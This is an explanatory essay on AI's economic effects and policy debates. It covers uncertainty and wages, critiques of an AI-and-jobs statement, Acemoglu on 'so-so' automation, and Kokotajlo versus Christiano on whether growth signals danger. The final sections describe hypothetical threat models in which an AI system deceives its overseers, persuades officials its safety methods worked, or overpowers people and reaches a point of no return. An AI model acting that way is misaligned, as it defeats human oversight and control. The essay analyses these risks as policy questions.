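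Articles about AI often contain good news as well as doubt. A report on a new model may mention both threatened jobs and faster growth. Reyes estimated that American share prices rose by about 0.6 per cent after the biggest jumps in his index, whereas uncertainty normally lowers them. So he built a second index, which counted articles about AI and the economy whether or not they mentioned uncertainty, and used only the movements in the first index that the second did not explain. This picks out months when journalists expressed unusual doubt about AI, given how much they were writing about it.

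Share prices fell only with the good news removed. Wages fell too, and were still below their previous path after three years. Weekly hours fell by nearly 0.2 per cent and recovered after about ten months.

However, the second index explains 99 per cent of the variation in the first, so all these results come from the remaining 1 per cent, over a little more than nine years of monthly data. In August 2026 Reyes published new estimates in *Uncertainty* that counted these unexplained movements only in months with a documented AI event, such as a model release or a new regulation. The estimated fall in share prices shrank from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent. Hours still fell by nearly 0.2 per cent, and wages still fell by about 0.1 per cent and stayed down. The effect on wages and hours therefore looks more robust than the effect on share prices.

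Reyes found that uncertainty about AI had little effect on total employment, and he did not measure investment, so his results do not show that it depresses hiring and investment in general. Hiring may have suffered in some industries. Employment fell most in information, followed by finance and professional services, but those industries are too small to change the national total much. Reyes doubts that postponed hiring and investment are the main mechanism. He suggests that workers who can't tell which of their skills will keep their value are in a poor position to ask for higher pay, and that firms cut hours before laying off people they have paid to train.

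If Reyes is right, waiting does harm that would not show up in unemployment or output, the figures governments mostly watch. Waiting may not end the uncertainty either, since each new model raises questions about the next one. Both points support the signatories. But one of the three events that pushed the index up was a government policy, the 2023 executive order. Articles about it described concerns over its scope, how officials would enforce it and what it would cost companies to comply. A government that promises to steer AI without explaining how may add to the uncertainty that is holding wages down. Reyes himself recommends tracking wages and hours in each industry and aiming help at the workers affected, which is closer to Brynjolfsson's request for data.

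### The case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was among the statement's fiercest critics. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said he hoped AI would be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the internet was in the 1990s. But he complained that his fellow economists had forgotten how economics judges a proposed regulation.

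Economists start by presuming that markets work. Anyone who wants to regulate should first identify a market failure, which is a situation where free exchange leaves people worse off than they need be, as when a factory pays nothing for the smoke it sends over its neighbours. They should then show that a rule could fix the failure, and finally consider how the rule itself might go wrong. According to Cochrane, the signatories had done none of this and had said only that AI could do something.

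Cochrane also thinks job loss is the wrong thing to worry about. People feared for the monks when Gutenberg began printing with movable type, and for farm workers when the tractor arrived, but those workers or their children found other work. In Britain, automated looms reduced the wages of skilled weavers, but they also made cloth so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and the mills ended up employing more workers than before. Cochrane expects AI to have similar effects. An employee who no longer has to answer email can do more of the rest of the job, and two people with an idea can start a company without hiring a legal department.

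Acting too early can do harm. Cochrane blames vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation and for keeping genetically modified crops out of Europe. He argues that established businesses exploit such fears to keep out competitors, and that a regulator who must approve chatbots before release will soon be deciding what they may say about elections. Protecting jobs can also hurt workers. If firing someone is slow and costly, firms hesitate to hire, which makes it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs. Cochrane found these mistakes in an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which asked officials to consider worker-owned companies and subsidised employment. He saw these as old proposals being given a new justification.

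Cochrane would deal with problems as they appear. Acemoglu had written that societies need to pay more attention to innovation because disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. In an earlier essay, Cochrane agreed that it can, but replied that if nobody can foresee the consequences, regulators can't either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprinted the passage.

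Cochrane applies the same rule to optimistic forecasts. He told the Cato Institute that Congress should not count on AI to fix the federal budget, and that the Federal Reserve should not cut interest rates now in anticipation of a productivity boom that has yet to arrive.

Smith's objection is more practical. The statement says that people must act but not what they should do, and he expects its organisers to publish specific proposals later. Smith writes that by signing now he would in effect endorse policies he had not seen. The only clue he found to those policies was the word "steer", which he took to be Acemoglu's contribution, and he doubts that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will help workers and which will replace them. David Henderson, in *This is something*, accepts the statement's first two points but objects to the same word, which sounds to him like government control.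 Both men quote a joke from the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it.

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined his invitation to sign the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) calls the last part of the statement "upstream governance", meaning rules that governments write before they know what a technology will do. He points out that AI's effects may be mild, that existing institutions may cope, and that some of the new rules may be bad. His rewritten version of the statement keeps the call to understand AI but replaces the references to guardrails and steering with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

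Some critics questioned the signatories' motives. Cochrane noted that AI companies have spent enormous sums on models that rivals can soon overtake, so they have reason to welcome rules that keep rivals out. The political scientist Dave Karpf called the statement a request for research funding, and thought its real effect was to keep the public talking about how revolutionary AI will be. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers*, the signatories included ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI. Korinek is on leave from his university to run a research group at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). These incentives and ties are good reasons to read any later proposals closely, particularly a proposal for licences. But the affiliations of 16 people can't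 explain why the rest of the more than 200 signed, and Acemoglu has spent years criticising the companies' claims.

### What the job figures can bear

Much of the case for waiting depends on the labour market being healthy. Cochrane pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent. Smith showed that the employment rates of Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were almost the same as before ChatGPT, and cited a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more workers than others in their industry. He also noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, once predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but their pay and numbers have since risen.

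A month later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of payroll records, with data up to June 2026. They agree with Smith that there is no sign of widespread job displacement. But they find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since the first version, a year earlier. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers.

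Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose 100 young people would have found work as programmers or in customer service, and only 81 do. If the other 19 take jobs in shops and restaurants, their age group's employment rate does not change. Smith's figures show how many young people have jobs, and the payroll study shows which jobs they have. A 19 per cent gap is therefore not the same as 19 per cent unemployment, though it may still mean lower pay and a worse start to a career.

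Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain since 2022. But the Yale Budget Lab reported in June that measures of AI use showed no connection to changes in employment or unemployment. Cochrane suspects that graduate hiring simply comes in waves and that many graduates have studied the wrong subjects. That might explain a bad year for all graduates, but it does not readily explain why young workers in exposed occupations lost ground while experienced workers in the same occupations did not.

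People also read the same figure in opposite ways. McAfee cites the recent rise in job advertisements for software developers as evidence against displacement. Platformer reports that these advertisements have risen by 15 per cent since February 2025, but that 71 per cent of the increase is for senior roles. It takes this as a sign that employers are giving beginners' work to AI. Both readings are reasonable until someone tracks what happens to individual beginners.

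Smith is right that nothing in these figures amounts to an emergency. They are weaker evidence against Korinek, who argues that a government has to start before the damage is visible. In his model of full automation, wages rise before they collapse, so he would expect a healthy labour market for a while whether or not full automation is coming. That makes his position a little too hard to refute. If good figures can't count against the need to act, the signatories should explain to the public what evidence would.

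### Does "act now to understand" mean acting blind?

DeLong found the phrase "act now to understand" self-contradictory. He thought people should think first, then reach a rough consensus, then act, although he added that he might have signed the statement anyway because it asks for so little. Cochrane objected that economists already produce an enormous number of papers about AI, and he could see no market failure that stopped them from producing more. He suspected the Stanford organisers of wanting subsidies. He also doubted that more research would help, and compared it to attempts to estimate the economic effects of climate change a century ahead, which he considers very low quality.

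He is probably right that another hundred speculative papers would add little, but better data would help. Economists cannot measure what happens to young programmers without payroll records, and the best of those records belong to ADP, a private company that shares them with Stanford for the Canaries Dashboard. The dashboard is one of three projects in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which began publishing this summer. Everyone who makes policy or chooses a career can use the results, but no single firm gains enough from them to pay for collecting the data from all its competitors. Economists call this a public good, one of the standard market failures that Cochrane asks for.

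The objection that governments would be acting blind also doesn't apply to collecting data. A government needs to know roughly what AI will do to write a good rule for it, but not to count how many beginners lose their jobs. Finding that hardly any do would still be useful. Cochrane's criticism therefore doesn't undermine the statement's call for understanding, though it does undermine the call for steering, at least until someone says what the steering would consist of.

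Insurance and preparation fall somewhere in between. A worker can insure a house against fire but can hardly buy private insurance against the decline of an occupation, so the signatories could again point to a market that fails to provide something people want. Platformer mentions some proposals of this kind, none of which requires predicting which occupations will shrink. They include an overhaul of unemployment insurance, help with moving costs for people who lose their jobs, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

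McAfee and Korinek are closer on this middle ground than the titles of their texts suggest. McAfee wants the capability to respond quickly, and Korinek says that societies can't improvise their institutions in the middle of a transformation. An unemployment office that could pay three times as many claims next year as this year would satisfy both, and building one means acting now, before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

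The readers who replied to McAfee identified the weak point in his version, which is whether institutions can respond quickly enough. One wrote that Congress still had not dealt with the harm social media does to children, after well over a decade, and asked why anyone would expect it to respond quickly to AI. Another thought that rules written in advance might "freeze the wrong future", but that institutions might never catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate. The same doubt applies to Cochrane's plan to react in real time. If Congress is slow and clumsy, there is reason to distrust both the rules it writes early and its ability to fix problems later.

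### How far precedent reaches

Cochrane relies on history, and the signatories say that history is about to stop being a guide. Neither claim settles the matter by itself.

In all of Cochrane's examples, machines took over some tasks and left others that people could move to. The tractor, for example, could not do factory work. His examples are therefore strong evidence about an AI that can do some tasks and not others, the kind Jones expects for decades. They provide little evidence about the case in which AI and robots can do every task, because no earlier technology has come close to that. The disagreement about precedent is thus the same as the disagreement about bottlenecks in the previous section.

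The history is also less comforting than Cochrane's summary of it, and he himself says that the skilled weavers lost wages. DeLong sees the danger as a fast version of what happened to hand textile workers between 1775 and 1850. Machines made exactly the same product and the value of handwork collapsed, while the prices of what those workers needed to buy did not fall to match. Total employment rose and the workers' grandchildren were better off, but neither helped a weaver in 1820 make a living. If AI compressed the same 75-year process into ten years, many more people would have to change occupation mid-career, and fewer could leave the adjustment to their children.

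The signatories cannot simply declare AI unprecedented, because people have said that about many technologies, and growth in the United States stayed close to 2 or 3 per cent a year through all of them. McAfee believes that AI will transform the economy but does not expect anything unprecedented by 2030. DeLong considers the comparison with the Industrial Revolution misleading, because economies have changed at least as much several times since. The long record is a sensible place to start, and anyone who expects a departure from it should give reasons. But the record does not rule out a departure, and the case for insurance requires only a modest chance of one.

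Cochrane lists technologies that governments unwisely held back, but he does not list harms that grew while governments waited. A fair count would include both, and one of McAfee's readers immediately supplied an example of such a harm. Cochrane's interviewer, Ryan Bourne, pointed out that American officials had sped up the mRNA vaccines by promising to buy them in advance, and Cochrane agreed that this had worked well. This exception is useful because the government knew exactly what it wanted, a vaccine against one virus, while nobody has yet specified an AI that "complements humans" nearly as precisely.

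### Jobs and security

Smith distinguishes AI's economic effects from its security risks, a distinction missing from most of the debate over the statement. He writes that inaction may be the right economic policy, but that AI "presents a very severe security threat, and we must act on that". Cochrane partly agrees. He considers cyberattacks a greater danger than job losses, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet greater than both. But he does not conclude that governments should act early. He argues that aeroplanes were also dangerous at first, and no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps.

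Smith gives no argument for treating displacement and attacks differently, but there is a good one. Displacement shows up in payroll records, though imperfectly, and a government that responds late can still compensate people, though perhaps badly. An attack by a single group may come without any warning in the economic statistics, and compensation cannot undo the deaths it causes.

Cochrane's own test also gives different results for job losses and misuse. When a firm replaces ten clerks with software, the clerks lose, but customers and owners gain, and most economists would not call that a market failure. When a company releases a model that criminals use to attack a hospital, the hospital bears a cost that the company does not, just as a factory's neighbors bear the cost of its smoke. This meets the first of Cochrane's conditions, which job losses alone do not, but it does not show that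 any particular rule would help.

The comparison with aircraft fits only some security threats. Engineers could learn from early crashes because each one killed only a few people and left wreckage to examine. Most fraud and many cyberattacks are similar, in that banks and hospitals suffer losses, find out what went wrong and improve their defences. People can "react in real time" only if the first accident is tolerable. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that people could no longer control would not give them the same opportunity to learn.

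The statement names only one risk, job displacement. Its organisers thus chose the risk for which the case for waiting is strongest, and the argument that followed was mostly about employment rates. Those rates are some evidence about displacement but none about whether someone could use a model to attack a power grid, and Smith does not use them as evidence about that.

He refused to sign because the statement did not say what anyone should do, but he does not say what anyone should do about security. The choice of measure matters because a security measure may also affect the economy. Bourne mentioned that at least two signatories support making companies convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Such a rule might reduce the danger of an attack, but it would also raise costs for small competitors and delay useful products, which are the economic harms that Smith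 and Cochrane want to avoid.

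## Whether small gains make caution cheaper

The minister's second adviser thinks a country loses little by holding back a technology with small benefits. Erik Hoel and Daron Acemoglu make similar arguments, but about different dangers. Hoel weighs AI's small benefits against a risk to human survival, while Acemoglu weighs them against lost jobs. Acemoglu wants to change what kind of AI companies build more than how fast they build it.

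### Hoel's bad trade

Hoel wrote his essay for The Intrinsic Perspective in mid-2024, when The Economist had just reported that AI had almost no visible effect on rich countries' productivity figures. He explains this with what he calls the supply paradox. AI learns best where data is most plentiful, as with internet commentary, but such plentiful material is worth little. Data that might support deeper scientific work is often scarce or restricted.

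He argued that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, so creating something equally or more intelligent is dangerous in the long run. This argument does not depend on any particular disaster. He did not think the danger was close, and said trouble might be a hundred years away. Companies seemed to have made their chatbots easy to control, and he saw no sign that AI was speeding up its own development. But he thought AI had already introduced the risk without yet delivering the benefits.

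The weakness in Hoel's argument is that it compares what AI had earned by 2024 with what AI might do by 2124. One reader objected in the comments at The Intrinsic Perspective that an AI smarter than people would also have a major economic impact. Hoel could answer that today's systems bring the dangerous ones closer, but they would bring the later benefits closer too.

His view of AI's abilities is also out of date. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu, who is no AI enthusiast, praised recent advances in coding and mathematical proof. He still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. If Acemoglu is right, slow adoption now explains more of the missing productivity than the supply paradox does.

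### Why Acemoglu expects little growth and lost jobs

Acemoglu forecasts small productivity gains from AI and also calls for steering its development. He sees these positions as consistent, since a machine that saves a firm very little can still replace a worker.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Automation and New Tasks*, work out when this hurts workers as a group. The total wages an industry pays equal the value it adds multiplied by the workers' share of that value. Automation raises the value but lowers the share. For example, a hypothetical industry might add £100 million of value and pay 60 per cent of it, or £60 million, in wages before automation cuts the workers' share to 57 per cent.

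- If the machines raise value added by 1 per cent, wages fall to £57.6 million.
- If they raise it by 10 per cent, wages rise to £62.7 million.

When two technologies take over the same tasks from workers, only the one that raises productivity a lot makes the industry grow enough to make up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology with small productivity gains "so-so". *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of the self-checkout kiosk, which passes the cashier's scanning to the customer.

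Firms may even automate when doing so makes the country poorer. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, point to workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, for instance because their firm has a hit product and depends on their knowledge. To use invented numbers, suppose such a worker earns £50,000, could earn and produce £30,000 in another job, and does work that a £40,000 machine could do. The firm saves £10,000 by buying the machine. The country spends £40,000 to free up labour worth £30,000, so it loses £10,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at well-paid tasks of this kind.

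Acemoglu also thinks that a different kind of AI would bring larger gains. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that very large gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. He puts more hope in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before. On this view, steering development toward that kind of AI is hardly a sacrifice, because society gives up a small saving for a larger gain. Hoel's argument fails if AI turns out to be very useful, whereas Acemoglu's depends more on whether anyone can deliberately build the kind he favors.

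A low forecast does not always support Acemoglu's worry about jobs, however. His productivity estimate is small because he expects firms to automate few tasks and save little on each. Small savings make displacement harder to justify, but automating few tasks also means less displacement. If firms automated 25 per cent of tasks, as Goldman Sachs expects, rather than his 4.6 per cent, they would displace workers from over five times as many tasks. The savings may also be growing. In a 2026 World Bank talk, *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu said that AI agents had probably pushed them above the 14.4 per cent in his forecast. Larger savings would make automation less "so-so", but would also give firms more reason to automate.

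### Do usefulness and danger have the same source?

Several of Hoel's readers replied that AI becomes useful and dangerous for the same reason. One wrote at The Intrinsic Perspective that intelligent systems able to act on their own would most increase both productivity and the risk of catastrophe. If so, evidence that AI is not very useful is also evidence that it is not very dangerous.

Economists who study extinction often link it to the same technology that could bring abundance. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat human extinction and unprecedented abundance as possible results of an AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec calls the arrival of such an AI a filter, after which civilisation either grows much faster or vanishes. Someone who doesn't expect such an AI has little reason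 to expect either outcome.

A hypothetical example shows where Hoel and his critics disagree. Suppose AI brings a gain of 7 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 60.

- With these numbers, AI is worth having: 7 − (0.05 × 60) = +4.
- If the gain is only 0.7 and the possible loss is unchanged, it is not: 0.7 − (0.05 × 60) = −2.3.
- If the possible loss is also ten times smaller, AI is worth having again: 0.7 − (0.05 × 6) = +0.4.

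A lower forecast favours caution only if the harm does not shrink too much with the gain. With a gain of 0.7, AI remains a bad bet until the possible loss falls below 14, less than a quarter of the original 60.

These sums also hold only if caution removes the whole risk. A country that slows down alone gives up its 0.7 but may avoid only part of the expected loss of 3, since AI built elsewhere can still harm it. It benefits overall only if slowing down removes more than 23 per cent of the risk. One of Hoel's readers raised this problem when he asked how anyone would stop China from ignoring a pause.

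Another reader thought that benefit and danger looked "decoupled" in practice. ChatGPT had made it almost impossible for teachers to set essays as homework but, in this reader's opinion, had not made students better at writing them. That is a real harm with little benefit to offset it, though it is far from a catastrophe. A third reader pointed out that anyone who demands hard evidence of economic gains should demand the same for extinction, and that hard evidence for either was close to zero at the time.

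The most useful comment came from a reader who could not imagine an AI posing a serious risk of catastrophe unless it was very good at, for example, coding. AI has since become good at coding, but the productivity figures still show no clear effect from it. A large effect may not appear later either, since in Jones and Tonetti's model even infinitely productive software adds little to GDP. The readers are probably right that danger depends on what AI can do, but a growth forecast covers only what AI adds to GDP, which can stay small even as AI becomes more capable.

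### Which harms shrink with the gains

A firm that never buys an AI system has little reason to replace its clerks, so slow adoption limits both job losses and productivity gains. But if firms adopt AI widely and save little on each task, workers lose their jobs while the country gains almost nothing. A forecast of small gains then strengthens the case for helping those workers, and perhaps for discouraging that kind of automation.

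The harm from fraud depends less on the growth forecast. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool for automating work has to be almost flawless, because nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up its numbers. A fraudster can tolerate many mistakes. If he sends 100,000 messages and ten people pay, he may still make a profit despite a failure rate of 99.99 per cent. AI can therefore be too unreliable to raise growth much and still be used to steal people's savings. Slowing the next generation of models would not help much, though, because criminals can already use the present one.

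Firms have adopted AI most readily for writing software, and cyberattacks rely on the same skill. The software industry is a small part of the economy, but banks, hospitals and power grids all depend on its products, so an attack could cost far more than the industry adds to GDP. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Policymakers can learn almost nothing from a growth forecast about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

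Hoel's critics are most convincing about loss of control. An AI that cannot manage an ordinary office job is unlikely to outwit people who are trying to shut it down, so if growth is low because AI stays weak, this risk should fall steeply, perhaps to nothing. But growth could also be low for Jones's reason, that a few essential tasks still need people. AI could then be extremely capable even while growth is low, and the risk might hardly fall at all. A ten-year forecast is also weak evidence about the hundred years Hoel considers.

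Policymakers also cannot assume that the market already accounts for extinction risk. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argued in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that both markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing this risk, because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries, who do not pay for it.

### Can anyone steer AI?

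Acemoglu and colleagues use three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics to show what kind of technology they want. The first gives instructions so detailed that people without training can service a plane, and airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new line of work with few existing workers to displace. They count only technologies that create new tasks, like the third tool, as clearly "pro-worker".

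They give three reasons for the shortage of such tools. The large AI companies mostly sell automation software to other large companies, start-ups hope to be bought by those AI companies, and many researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal.

Noah Smith doubts that anyone can tell the three tools apart in advance. He writes at Noahpinion that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. The more general a technology is, the less its inventors know about how businesses will use it. Smith also asks who would steer technology, and complains that *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson's book on the subject, never answers. He expects any panel of experts to work from gut instinct and to reward and punish inventions more or less at random.

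Another economist, Joshua Gans, thinks the definition of pro-worker AI is confused in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it may lower the pay of those who already have it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore decline to call such tools clearly pro-worker. Gans replies that schools spread expertise too. Literate workers once earned a premium, he argues, yet nobody considers universal literacy bad for workers.

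Acemoglu and colleagues largely concede the point about foresight. They describe an AI assistant that guides and advises cleaners as they work, and compare it with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and only the intention differs. Employers might eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant for surveillance, and the three economists admit they have "no means to forecast which model will win out". An official who approved the assistant would be no better able to predict how employers would use it.

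Some of their nine proposals do not require that kind of foresight. The American tax code places a much heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that invest in software to replace them, and they would narrow this gap. The gap already encourages automation, and the government could reduce it without knowing which inventions will help workers. However, higher taxes on software and equipment would discourage useful investment as well as the "so-so" kind. That loss would be small if Acemoglu's forecast is right and considerable if Goldman Sachs's is, so in this case a lower forecast does reduce the expected loss from the policy.

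Acemoglu and colleagues begin their answer to who should decide with customers. American government insurance programmes pay for 43 per cent of the country's health care, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools up to the age of 18. Officials could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers and buy tools that meet those goals, without dictating exactly how people use them. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. That precedent shows that public money can speed up adoption, but an electronic health record is much easier to define than "AI that complements teachers". Competitive prizes would let officials judge tools by results, although Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure that American politics could tolerate many publicly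 funded failures.

According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Johnson argued at the paper's launch that people can change technology's direction. Acemoglu said that government could not do it alone and that researchers in the industry would also have to change their priorities. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests encouraging this by testing how well people perform together with an AI system, since developers work towards whatever the tests reward. Such testing doesn't require a panel of experts, and researchers can replace the tests if they turn out to measure the wrong thing.

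Both sides can draw on history. In a post on X quoted by Axios, Cochrane wrote that he was glad no self-appointed policymaker had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu points to the textile workers of early industrial Britain, whose wages stagnated or fell for decades. In *Not All Is Well with AI* he credits the improvement after the 1830s to political reform, organised labour and a redirection of technology. Even if he is right about the causes, people made those changes after seeing what the machines did, so the example better supports correcting a technology's course than choosing it in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940, and no government planned most of those.

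Smith and Gans have a good case against any scheme in which officials sort inventions into helpful and harmful ones, but a weaker one against taxing labour and software equally, or against a hospital system that tries a tool and keeps it if its nurses do better work. Autor himself aims to steer AI "modestly", which is about as much as the evidence can support.

Even successful steering would deal mainly with displacement. It might also reduce the risk of losing control, if companies built fewer systems meant to act without people. But it could make misuse worse, because a tool that lets beginners do an expert's work would help criminals as well as nurses. The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), a podcast episode about AI's dangers, lists lower barriers of skill and time as a reason to fear cybercrime and dangerous research by non-experts.

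## Whether growth is a good gauge of danger

A minister might decide to start worrying about AI when growth picks up. That plan works only if AI transforms the economy before it becomes dangerous, and Kokotajlo's 2020 essay is the best-known argument that the danger may come first.

### Two effects of the same technology

Kokotajlo reasons in four steps:

1. The date that matters is the point of no return. It could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training one. It could also come years earlier, if weaker systems have already sent things off course. He expects people to lose influence over the future gradually, over an extended period.
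2. AI speeds up growth only after someone has built systems that can do so and firms have put them to use.
3. AI also causes a point of no return only after someone has built systems capable of it, and after some delay. They may be different systems, and the delay may be longer or shorter.
4. Either event may therefore come first. Anyone who expects them to come together has to show that closely related abilities cause both and that the delays are similar.

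Some invented dates show how much the delays matter. Suppose systems that could speed up growth exist in year 3, but firms take eight years to adopt them. Suppose also that a system able to deceive the people in charge of it exists in year 5 and does irreversible damage within a year. The damage then comes in year 6 and the growth in year 11, even though the useful systems came first. If the deceptive system does not exist until year 15, the damage comes in year 16, and growth gives five years' warning.

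He then lists ways the danger could come before the growth. Some depend on cost. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. AI cannot speed up the whole economy until it is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could become the power behind a political faction. Other ways depend on speed. Growth takes time because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas power can be seized quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

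AI could bring the world to a point of no return without first speeding up economic growth. An AI system whose developers' safety methods had failed might only need to persuade officials that the methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. People could also bring this about using AI tools that have no aims of their own. A company that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the argument about them, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safeguards. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so the economy would never benefit from it. By one estimate, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could noticeably speed up world growth.

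Kokotajlo argues that the more such scenarios there are, the more likely it is that at least one will happen. Eight independent scenarios with a 3 per cent chance each would give a 22 per cent chance of at least one. But his scenarios are not independent, because several assume that AI can out-argue or overpower the people who oversee it. If that assumption is wrong, none of those scenarios would happen.

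His historical precedent is European colonial conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the point of no return came a century or more before the world economy accelerated.

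The example shows that power can shift on a huge scale while growth stays flat. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the conquerors were people backed by their own states and armies. He calls the analogy far from perfect and warns against relying on it heavily.

In the version he posted on the AI Alignment Forum, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he labelled his main conclusion a "strong opinion, lightly held". He accepts that the point of no return might come just as growth speeds up, or years afterwards. To show that growth is a poor gauge, he needs only to show that the order is uncertain. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth speeds up, but his scenarios show only that this is possible.

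### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to provide a warning. He predicts that "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, will be slow. By this he means that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over a complete eight-year period before it first doubles in two.

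These would be extraordinary growth rates. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, in eight years at 9 per cent, and in four years at 19 per cent. Korinek and Suh's model reaches about 19 per cent when machines can do every task. Existing statistics would be good enough to detect growth that fast.

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, companies will have built and sold very powerful AI, which will itself speed up growth enormously. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did. Companies could therefore deploy each generation, and the economy could benefit from it, months or years before a much better one arrived. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts Christiano's probability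 of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Some historical evidence supports his view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only before 3000 BC.

But Christiano's definition compares one growth rate with another, and neither measures danger. Kokotajlo illustrates this with an AI that matches human abilities but costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million per working year. Firms could not use it to replace ordinary staff, but it could still be clever enough to convince a government that the safeguards on it were sufficient. Growth would then speed up gradually, as Christiano predicts, but only after the point of no return.

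In another of his scenarios, growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent with no stage in between, yet people have plenty of warning. Weaker AI has already made a lot of money, smaller failures have alarmed everyone, and many different projects are competing. He would therefore judge whether a takeoff is slow by what happens before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, whether the leading systems differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether several projects share the lead, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are harder to measure than GDP but are a better guide to whether a government could still respond.

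An obvious objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some useful applications should come first. He replies that faster growth requires AI to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. The economists' models strengthen this reply. In both Goldman Sachs's forecast and Jones and Tonetti's preferred case, AI takes over a quarter or more of human work while growth rises by less than two percentage points a year. If they are right, AI could be doing a great deal of human work long before growth came near 9 per cent.

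Growth might even slow at first. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kokotajlo on the Alignment Forum, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on steam engines, electric motors and computers. Firms had to restructure at great expense to use these technologies, and this may have initially reduced output and employment. A government that waited for growth to rise could therefore mistake the early stage of a transformation for an ordinary slowdown.

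### Sectors that AI cannot easily enter

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, written in early 2023, the economist Eli Dourado gave another reason to expect weak growth. He went through the largest sectors of the American economy and asked what was holding each one back.

- In housing, the main problem is local rules on land use. The internet did not even break the grip of estate agents, who still took nearly 6 per cent of the price of most homes.
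- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant or a transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- In transport, the federal government opposed reducing the crews of freight trains by even one person, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.
- In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

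He was sure AI would disrupt one industry, the media, which makes up perhaps 2 per cent of world output. He wrote that growth will stay low, however good the models become, unless politicians remove the other obstacles. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* makes a similar point about medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will still depend on how fast regulators can approve them.

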